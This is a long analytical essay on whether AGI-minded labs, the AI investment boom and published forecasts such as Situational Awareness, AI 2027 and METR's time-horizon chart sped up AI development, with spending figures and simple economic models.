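Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Facebook would have continued to develop AI, and they needed no prompting from people who feared it. Google submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference in the winter of 2017–18, while Berkeley, Stanford and MIT submitted between 20 and 30 each. Facebook had already verbally offered one of OpenAI's first researchers about $1.25 million a year. Some leaders of these companies thought the fear was silly; in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings "hysterical". If such companies were going to build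 AGI anyway, the world gained something by having people who took the risk of extinction seriously run two of the leading laboratories.

Those people did change what was expected of a frontier laboratory. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its models' safeguards to how dangerous the models were, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Safety researchers at a small charity could have proposed the same rules, but competitors would have found them easier to ignore. A frontier laboratory can show that a safeguard is practical, hire people who might otherwise work only on capabilities, and tell governments from direct experience what is coming.

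One participant in the *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* debate observes that DeepMind had far more resources than OpenAI. If DeepMind had been the first to discover that bigger language models keep improving, it could have scaled them up faster, leaving less time between the first warning and AGI. On this view, OpenAI showed everyone the technology while it was still fairly weak, which gave governments and researchers longer to prepare, even if AGI itself came sooner.

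Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher who declared a financial interest in the company, defended Altman along these lines just after the board had briefly dismissed him. Achiam had strongly opposed commercialising AI in 2019, but by 2023 he thought that Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but better by "a huge margin" than the next most likely outcomes.

This defence is strongest on norms, because the frameworks exist and competitors adopted them. It is weaker on staff, because the safety researchers who joined OpenAI could probably have worked at DeepMind, which had its own safety group, so their presence at OpenAI was only partly a gain. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* reports that Yudkowsky grants that some of Anthropic's employees are "noticeably better than the pack" and OpenAI's managers noticeably worse. He adds that this makes no difference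 and that the law should treat them all alike. The defence works only for people who think that care could change the outcome, because a more careful builder offers little to someone who thinks that any superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone.

### Did the founders add effort or move it?

A new laboratory speeds up AI only by the work it adds. Displacement is the share of its work that the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. That share was high for OpenAI's first researchers. Sutskever came from Google, and others had offers from DeepMind or Facebook, so nearly all of them would have been doing AI research in 2016 even if Altman had never written to Musk.

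Moving researchers to a new laboratory can still add a lot of research. Suppose that OpenAI had 50 researchers and that 45 of them would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. If they were no more productive at OpenAI, it added the work of 5 people. If a shared goal and bigger experiments made each of them 30 per cent more productive, OpenAI did the work of 65 ordinary researchers, 20 more than the 45 lost elsewhere. If their old employers then replaced 20 of them with people from outside AI, the total addition would be about 40. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a list of the founders' previous employers isn't enough to work out how much research OpenAI added.

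OpenAI's funding was newer to AI research than its researchers were. Without OpenAI, Musk might have spent his $38 million on AI at Tesla, but Open Philanthropy would very probably not have given $30 million to Google. OpenAI also used its researchers differently, betting heavily on bigger language models when DeepMind was underestimating them, and its published results encouraged other companies to follow. Google had invented the transformer and had more chips than anyone, so it would probably have built something like GPT-3 on its own, though it might have taken a year or two longer and shared the results with fewer people.

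An even larger share of Anthropic's first staff came from similar work, since its founders had been building the same kind of model at OpenAI. OpenAI then hired replacements, so there were two competing laboratories instead of one. Some of the early money again came from people who feared AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Ordinary investors might not have supported a company that had no product and said it was reluctant to release one.

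The belief that AGI was coming was more clearly necessary for founding these laboratories than for their progress. In 2015 no sensible investor would have funded a non-profit that planned to give AGI away. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as one because they thought AGI was coming and feared who would build it. Anthropic's founders acted on a similar fear, but others were already competing to build AGI when they started. By October 2022, OpenAI was discussing an investment that valued it at about $20 billion. Musk complained to Altman that this was "a bait and switch", and Altman answered that OpenAI had needed too much capital to remain as it was.

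## ChatGPT and the investment boom: belief in AGI or belief in profit?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after Altman told Musk how much capital the company needed. Since then, most of the money for AI has come from companies that sell advertising, software and computing power. They can justify most of their spending to shareholders without mentioning AGI. If demand for AI products would have funded the race anyway, the founders' beliefs may have mattered much less than the account so far suggests.

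### A chatbot that others had held back

Google had demonstrated a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let only small groups of outsiders try a restricted version. Its managers worried that a chatbot that made things up would damage the company's reputation, and they wanted to protect its search business. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped build LaMDA, left after failing to persuade Google to release it. They opened their own chatbot, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022. That November, Meta released a science-writing model called Galactica but withdrew it three days later because it produced convincing nonsense. Anthropic was still using Claude only for research.

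ChatGPT was less of a technical leap than it seemed to the public. OpenAI had taken an existing language model, trained it further to hold a conversation, and put it on a free web page. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and, by one outside estimate, 100 million in two months.

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion more. On 6 February Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance. Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. By the end of March, Meta had given researchers its LLaMA model,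 Baidu had presented Ernie Bot in China, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day.

Microsoft and Google were racing for the search market. Microsoft told investors at the time that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year, so both companies had a reason to compete whether or not they believed in AGI.

The release also changed what people believed. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalls that the world took notice of ChatGPT, and much more so after GPT-4, when AGI was suddenly "no longer a crazy thing to consider". For many executives and investors, belief in AGI probably resulted from the boom's first successes rather than causing them.

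### What the companies spent

Capital spending is money a company spends on buildings, chips and other equipment it will use for years. The companies with the largest data centre networks, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are often called hyperscalers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the following totals. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on the year before |
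|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

Other counts differ by tens of billions, depending on which companies they include and how they treat leases. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blogger's tally of company reports, found that in July 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $735 billion to $750 billion that year. Epoch AI, a research group, used official filings from those four companies and the software company Oracle, and found that their spending grew 72 per cent a year from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025.

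The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Before ChatGPT existed, the companies were already spending $159 billion a year on search, video, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI notes that no company publishes the exact share that goes to AI. Some of the recent growth comes from higher prices. Amazon raised its plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, so the extra $20 billion buys no additional computing.

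The fall in spending in 2023 does not fit well with the view that excitement about AGI made the companies invest more. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows that Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut their spending in the year after ChatGPT's release. Google's spending took more than a year to accelerate. Only Microsoft, which had OpenAI's models to sell, responded quickly, increasing its spending by 45 per cent. But data centres take a long time to plan and build, and Meta was redesigning its own for AI, so some decisions made in 2023 appear only in the 2024 figures.

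### Customers already paying

The simplest reason to build a data centre is customer demand. In the summer of 2026, Amazon told investors that it would not be able to meet all of that year's demand, and probably not all of 2027's either. Microsoft also said that demand exceeded its capacity. Sales figures support these claims, though executives have a strong incentive to make them when shareholders are complaining about costs. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose by 82 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026).

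Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes both its revenue and its capital spending, so we can roughly check whether the spending could be profitable. AWS's capital spending was $96.5 billion in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, its quarterly revenue had grown by 39 per cent in a year, to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites figures from the Financial Times. That growth is worth about $52 billion a year in extra sales. Suppose that two-thirds of the $96.5 billion went on computers that last five years and the rest on buildings that last 25, which is close to Microsoft's mix. Replacing them would cost about $14 billion a year, and a 10 per cent return for investors would add nearly $10 billion. If half of the extra sales went on electricity, staff and other running costs, the remaining $26 billion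 would cover both the replacements and the return.

On this estimate, AWS could have justified its 2025 spending with customers it had found within a year. The estimate is crude, since some of the new sales came from equipment bought in other years. But unless it is badly wrong, a company could have had good reason to spend the money without believing in AGI.

The case that expected profit explains the spending is weaker for 2026. If AWS keeps the 88 per cent share of Amazon's capital spending that it had in the spring, it will spend about $194 billion, twice as much as in 2025. It would then need nearly $100 billion a year in additional sales. Its revenue was running at $184 billion a year, so growth would have to rise from 39 per cent to more than 50 per cent. That forecast is optimistic about customer demand, but a manager could make it without any opinion about superintelligence.

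The number of people using AI also makes commercial optimism reasonable. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. But most people use chatbots for free, and serving them costs money, so the figure is better evidence that people want AI than that they will pay for the data centres. Businesses seem more likely to pay. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, carried out between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 per cent expected to raise it.

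Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier. About 93 per cent of it came from data centres. Much of this revenue is the same money that hyperscalers report as capital spending. A cloud company that orders chips in 2026 is guessing what its customers will want in 2027 and beyond, and Nvidia makes the sale even if the guess is wrong. Record chip sales therefore show that companies expect demand, which their spending plans already showed.

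Some of the customers are guessing too. Oracle has $664 billion in contracted future revenue, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, and builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta. By late 2025 OpenAI had announced infrastructure deals worth about $1 trillion with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and Broadcom. OpenAI can honour these deals only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep funding it. Oracle can treat OpenAI as an ordinary customer, even though OpenAI's investors may be paying for a chance at AGI. So belief in AGI can increase a company's revenue even if its managers don't share that belief.

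### Fear of a rival's lead

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors on a call in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much (Asia Business Daily, *Overinvestment Is Better*). He added that Google could find other uses for any infrastructure that AI turned out not to need. Mark Zuckerberg went further on a podcast in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would run a greater risk by building too slowly if superintelligence arrived in three years and the company had planned for five.

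The two arguments have the same form, and a standard business calculation shows how much building they can justify. Suppose that demand for a company's computing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, so the average is 50. Each unit that the company builds and doesn't need costs it 1, and each unit that it needs and hasn't built costs it 4 in lost business. It should keep building until the expected loss from building one more unit equals the expected loss from not building it. That happens at 80 units, where there is a 20 per cent chance of needing the next unit (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) and an 80 per cent chance of wasting it (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). The company should therefore build 80 units, even though it expects to need 50 on average.

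Now suppose a rival expands. Customers the first company turns away used to wait, but now they go to the rival and may never come back, so a missing unit costs 9 instead of 4. The company should now build 90 units, even though it has learned nothing new about AI or about how much its customers want. The rival can make the same calculation about the first company, and the rival's expansion confirms that falling short is dangerous.

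A chain of such responses can multiply a small amount of real demand, much as the loop between belief and progress multiplies a small push. If Amazon adds $10 billion of capacity for a customer, and Google and Amazon then take turns matching half of each other's latest increase, they end up adding $20 billion in total, only half of it for the customer. The matching rate is invented, but each company's belief that its rival will build is self-fulfilling, as it was for the two laboratories earlier.

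The belief driving the investment need not be a belief in AGI. In the 1990s telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, partly because each was afraid that others would own the internet. Quartz reports that Pichai compared AI with the internet when he spoke to the BBC in November 2025. He said that the industry can "overshoot", and that there was clearly a lot of excess investment in the internet, though the internet was still profound. He added that no company, including Google, would be immune if the boom collapsed.

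Google's fear is also defensive. Its managers conceded in the autumn of 2026 that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot were not yet earning as much advertising revenue as traditional search links. A company that expected only profit from AI might have waited, but Google could not, because people who wanted AI answers could get them from OpenAI. An investment manager said in CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* that "it seems that these companies are trying to one-up each other" on spending.

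Microsoft's behaviour in late 2024 shows that a company can resist the pressure to build faster. It slowed construction, gave up gigawatts of data-centre leases and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, so it probably knew as much as any outsider about what OpenAI wanted to build. It reversed that forecast a quarter later, and its spending still rose by 56 per cent in 2025. Microsoft hasn't fully explained the pause or the reversal. Either fear of rivals or a rush of new orders would account for the reversal.

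### Expectation of AGI

Among the four biggest spenders, Meta is the clearest example of a company spending because it expects AGI. It has no cloud business for renting out computing power, and Zuckerberg talks openly about superintelligence. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer downgraded Meta's shares in October 2025 because of the "unknown revenue opportunity" in superintelligence. The shares fell 11 per cent in a day, but Meta still increased its spending. Zuckerberg could do this because he controls most of the shareholders' votes.

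Even Meta has a commercial reason to spend on AI. It uses AI to target advertisements and to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and it says this has already improved its advertising business. It is unclear whether better advertisements can justify spending $130 billion to $145 billion in one year. Platformonomics doubts it and suspects that Meta doesn't know what all the computing is for. If that is right, Meta's spending depends on a belief that something very valuable, which Zuckerberg calls superintelligence, will turn up.

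OpenAI's commitments are even harder to explain without a belief in AGI. Altman wrote in December 2025 that OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within ten years. Some investors are also deliberately betting on AGI, including a fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. But investors in AI companies range from people who believe in AGI to people who hope to sell their shares to a believer next year, and the companies' accounts don't show how much money came from each group.

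What executives say about AGI is poor evidence of whether they expect it. A chief executive who privately expects superintelligence may talk to nervous shareholders only about cloud revenue. Another, with no particular view, may bring up superintelligence because talking about it attracts researchers and raises the share price.

### Borrowing against future profits

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for this spending out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle earned $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses and put $556.9 billion into capital spending, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, which draws on a Reuters analysis. It was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending had exceeded their cash earnings. They cut share buybacks by 83 per cent and borrowed.

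The Bank of England warned about this borrowing on 26 November 2026. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, Reuters) explains that the hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year. Share prices still looked "stretched" despite recent falls, and depended heavily on companies making the profits that investors expected from AI. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion when leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment are added to the debt.

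Financing becomes circular when the same companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which uses the money to rent computing from a cloud company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. All three can report growth even though nobody outside the circle has paid for anything. The investment is justified if the laboratory later finds enough customers, but otherwise all three companies lose revenue together.

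Debt makes the boom depend on expectations in another way. A company that spends its own cash can carry on through a few disappointing years, but one that borrows has to convince lenders again every time it needs more. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) quotes the Bank's warning that the hyperscalers' arrangements could come under strain if people expected less revenue from AI. The Bank's July report had already listed continued access to financing among the conditions for the profits priced into shares. Investors' confidence therefore sustains the funding for data centres that could prove them right.

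Lenders, though, have little reason to care about AGI. Someone who lends Google money at 5 per cent earns the same whether Google builds a superintelligence or a slightly better search engine, as long as Google can pay. When Google sold a 100-year bond, investors offered ten times as much money as it wanted. They were probably thinking of Google's advertising profits, and can hardly have expected AI to end the world. As borrowing replaces the companies' own cash, more of the boom depends on people who want steady revenue. Even Zuckerberg has less freedom than he did, because in the third quarter of 2026 Meta spent more cash than it earned for the first time since it went public in 2012.

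### What a fall in expectations would reveal

A fall in expectations might show which belief was driving the spending. If the main reason was customer demand, cloud companies with full data centres would keep building even as share prices fell, and Meta would probably cut first. If it was fear of rivals, no company would want to cut first, but once one did, the others would feel safer and follow quickly. If it was belief in AGI, companies would accept years of losses as long as AI kept improving, but would lose confidence if it stalled, even if revenue was still growing.

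Investors' expectations fell in the autumn of 2026. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology shares, was briefly 20 per cent below its October record. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to invest more. Yet Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had recently raised their forecasts, and the four largest spenders planned to spend $232 billion in the last quarter of the year.

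This is weak evidence against the idea that investors' enthusiasm drives the spending from month to month. It doesn't yet show whether companies are building because of customer demand, rivalry or belief in AGI, because all three would keep them building for a few months, and a company can't easily abandon a half-finished data centre. The market also fell for several reasons at once, including inflation, new tariffs and an election that made stricter regulation of AI more likely, and none of these is evidence of whether AGI is near.

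A future cut in AI investment could also be misread as a loss of belief in AGI. S&P Global (2026) argues that investment booms turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Higher interest rates alone could cause that, and executives who still believed in AGI would have to stop building because they couldn't borrow.

### How much of the spending needs AGI?

A deliberately generous estimate is that about a third of the spending depends on belief in AGI. The midpoints of the companies' July forecasts for 2026 add up to about $742 billion. If all of Meta's $137 billion is a bet on superintelligence, and a fifth of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft spend, or $121 billion, goes on computing for laboratories that could not pay without investors who expect AGI, then belief in AGI accounts for $258 billion, or 35 per cent. The fifth is a guess, and the true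 share is probably well below a third, because Meta earns money from better advertising and the laboratories have millions of paying customers. Current customers and the fear of losing them to a rival can explain most of the rest of the spending.

Belief in AGI may still have greatly affected when the boom began. People who expected AGI founded OpenAI, and OpenAI released a chatbot while Google, with more money and equally good researchers, was holding one back. Without OpenAI, another company would almost certainly have started the boom, since Character.AI was already open to the public and Anthropic had Claude ready. But if the boom had started a year later and then followed the same path, the hyperscalers would have spent about $416 billion in 2026 instead of $777 billion.

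## Forecasts published as warnings: "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" and capability measurements

Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay about AGI in June 2024, and two years later he was managing more than $20 billion of investors' money. If warnings about AI speed up its development, the effect should be visible in cases like his.

Some readers of a published forecast learn only what they would soon have found out anyway. Others start building or funding AI, and still others become more cautious or call for regulation. Some of these reactions are easier to observe than others. A large American fund has to disclose its shareholdings, but an engineer who reads a frightening scenario and turns down a job at a frontier laboratory may tell only a few friends. The known cases therefore probably make forecasts seem to speed up AI more than they do.

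### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, alleging that he had leaked information. He said he had shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier pointed out gaps in the company's security, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Two months later he published his 165-page essay. According to Interactive Brokers' summary, its central forecast was that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and would then begin to improve itself.

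Aschenbrenner also argued that superintelligence would bring such a large military advantage that governments had to treat it as a matter of national security, and that America had to lead. He wanted the core infrastructure for AGI under American control, out of reach of any dictator. He also thought that the laboratories guarded their secrets badly and that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence. A reader who accepted these arguments had reasons to hurry and tighten security, but little reason to stop.

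Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with influence in Washington as well as Silicon Valley, and The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that his essay gained traction among policymakers. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, recommended it on social media in September 2024. Its effect on what officials did is much harder to establish, because the United States had already been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

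His effect on investors is easier to trace. Later in 2024 he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*. The fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025. Estimates of its peak in 2026 range from more than $20 billion to $45 billion, perhaps because the larger figure includes shares bought with borrowed money. In July Aschenbrenner reported a return of 439 per cent for the first half of the year. Days later, AI shares fell, his banks demanded cash, and he had to sell nearly all the fund's public shares to a rival firm, Citadel. In November the fund still had more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including about $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's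 *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). He was discussing borrowing again and raising more money in 2027.

The fund added less to the building of AI than these sums suggest. When it bought a chipmaker's shares on the stock exchange, the money went to the previous owner of the shares. The purchase could indirectly help the chipmaker raise money by lifting its share price, especially as other investors copied Aschenbrenner's trades. Private investments are more likely to put cash into a company. But even if the whole $10 billion were new money for AI developers, it would equal only 1.3 per cent of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending in 2026. Anthropic hopes to go public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the fund's stake less than half of one per cent of the company. Somebody else would surely have bought that stake if the fund had not. The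 fund also backed MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips and may have had fewer other investors to turn to.

The essay could have influenced far more money than its author controlled. But the boom was already under way when the essay came out, and large companies could see in their own budgets the trend that Aschenbrenner predicted would continue.

### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the same year as Aschenbrenner and started a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to beat its American competitors and China. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI's help. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had avoided a big push for AI, nationalises Chinese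 AI research, and his spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model.

Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* summarises the scenario's later chapters, in which human researchers contribute nothing by June 2027 and AI does all the research by September, fifty times faster than people did. The story then has two endings. In one, an oversight committee votes to slow down, and humanity survives to settle the solar system. In the other, the race continues and AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

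"AI 2027" drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it entertaining, which helps to explain its success. Vice President JD Vance referred to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article based on a report in The Guardian. He also said he did not know whether the government could pause AI even if it seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause. Vance thus took the danger seriously but still gave competition with China as a reason not to stop, though he may well have held that view before reading the scenario.

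Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society and now works at Anthropic, objected soon after publication. She said the authors made the events seem "basically inevitable" by stressing their record as forecasters, although they hoped these events would not happen. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica, she argued that forecasters are part of the world they describe and that a prominent forecast can help bring about a vague trend. In venture capital, for example, hype attracts money to a product, and the money then makes the product win. She wanted the authors to show readers where a decision by a company or a government could change the outcome. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario discouraging. If other safety researchers reacted that way, the scenario could have reduced caution even if it led nobody to start building AI.

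Jessica gave an example of a forecast that may have defeated itself. Some people think confident predictions that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 persuaded some of her supporters that they didn't need to vote. Jessica admitted that this is an explanation after the fact, but it shows that the dispute depends on what readers tend to do once they believe a forecast. An executive who expects a rival to win, by contrast, will probably speed up.

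Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues had already said in a footnote that they were "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. This addresses their intentions, but Huang's objection was mainly about effects. Kokotajlo told her that he did not expect to influence events very much and that policy recommendations would follow. He also thought it better to start a broad public conversation than to rely on a few powerful people. Huang replied that he probably underrated his influence and could have waited until the recommendations were ready.

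He sounded more worried in a podcast interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He feared that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their investor presentations, and would use China or a careless competitor to justify cutting corners on safety. He said this kept him awake at night "a bit". But he thought the companies would do what they wanted anyway and would find something else to cite. He said that if a bus is heading for a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver hits the accelerator, and he thought the benefits of telling the public were well worth the risk.

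Kokotajlo's defence requires *AI 2027* to influence the public more than it influences the companies. That is plausible, because people at the companies had little to learn from it. Before it came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and Kokotajlo says many of their employees expected something like the scenario. But investors and officials knew less, and they are the members of the public most able to fund or order a race. A presentation to investors that quoted the scenario would confirm Kokotajlo's fear, but it wouldn't show that the investors needed persuading.

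### How the dates moved

"AI 2027" gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, not as a certainty. Its authors' medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. The milestones in the table differ, so it shows the direction of these changes better than their size.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
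|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| Start of 2026 | Fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Every author of the update expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

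A superhuman AI researcher here means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in programming. The November change came after a report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

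These revisions also provide a rough check on the claim that such forecasts are self-fulfilling. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. So the industry did not simply keep to the scenario's timeline. Progress might have been slower still without the scenario, but nobody can tell that from these figures.

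By August 2026 the authors had published their recommendations in a policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a proposal for American regulation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions both. The frightening scenario had reached readers more than a year earlier.

### METR's time horizons

METR is best known for a chart of AI models' time horizons. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to how long each task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

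A model's horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the AI can work by itself, according to a clarification by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026). A 10-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can reliably do 10-hour jobs. Suppose a model has even odds of success on a 10-hour task, and halving the length of a task doubles those odds. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at 5 hours and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, at 2.5 hours. An employer who needs work done properly four times out of five could therefore use the model only for tasks that would take a person up to 2.5 hours.

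METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, which a forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. On 20 November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Starting from 27 hours, a year of growth at the older rate would bring horizons to about 89 hours, a little over two working weeks, compared with 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, at the newer rate. That difference would matter a great deal to an investor deciding how many data centres to fund.

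Investors use METR's chart. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR when they wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. The forum post *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes them and also lists an article in The Atlantic that treats the chart as evidence against an AI bubble. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon, and repeats the half-serious idea that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets.

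METR set out to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of AI progress, but it has also given investors a simple reason to fund more of it. Some people in AI safety therefore think that METR's leaders underestimate how much they contribute to acceleration. A related complaint is that people who think hard about advanced AI give developers ideas about what to try next. The usual reply is that this matters much less now that every large laboratory discusses AGI than it did when few researchers believed in it.

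The hyperscalers' spending was already growing fast when METR published its chart in March 2025, so the chart probably didn't start the boom. It may have helped to sustain investment afterwards, when investors were looking for reasons to stay confident. Competition over time horizons could also steer research towards long programming tasks, but the companies already had customers for that work. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026.

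The charge is more serious if the chart's critics are right. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Lee points out that the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, so some of the apparent acceleration might have been noise. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. If the chart overstates what models can do and investors believe it, their money could help produce models as capable as the chart implied. That would be close to Merton's original case, in which the belief starts out false.

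The later, harder tasks address part of Lee's complaint, but the answers to METR's tasks are still easier to check than most office work. The growth looks real, but it is still uncertain how well it translates into useful labour.

### The November report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study that alarmed people much more than the chart had. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution was therefore five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a result less than a 4 per cent chance. They called for companies to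 pause frontier development or greatly slow it.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks people should already have known what the report told them. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things publicly, and a document released with one of Anthropic's models six weeks before the report had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Yet professional forecasters who had read the companies' statements changed their minds only after METR's visit. A company with shares to sell gains from saying that its research is accelerating, so an outside measurement can add evidence even when the company has already made the same claim.

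Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep it secret. But if McCandlish was right, the details outsiders would need to check the warning would also help rivals act on it. METR published the conclusion without much of the evidence, which probably limited the help to competitors and left sceptics unconvinced.

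The finding had an immediate use in safety. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which can be applied only if somebody measures the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that the company had crossed that threshold.

### Forecasters who became builders

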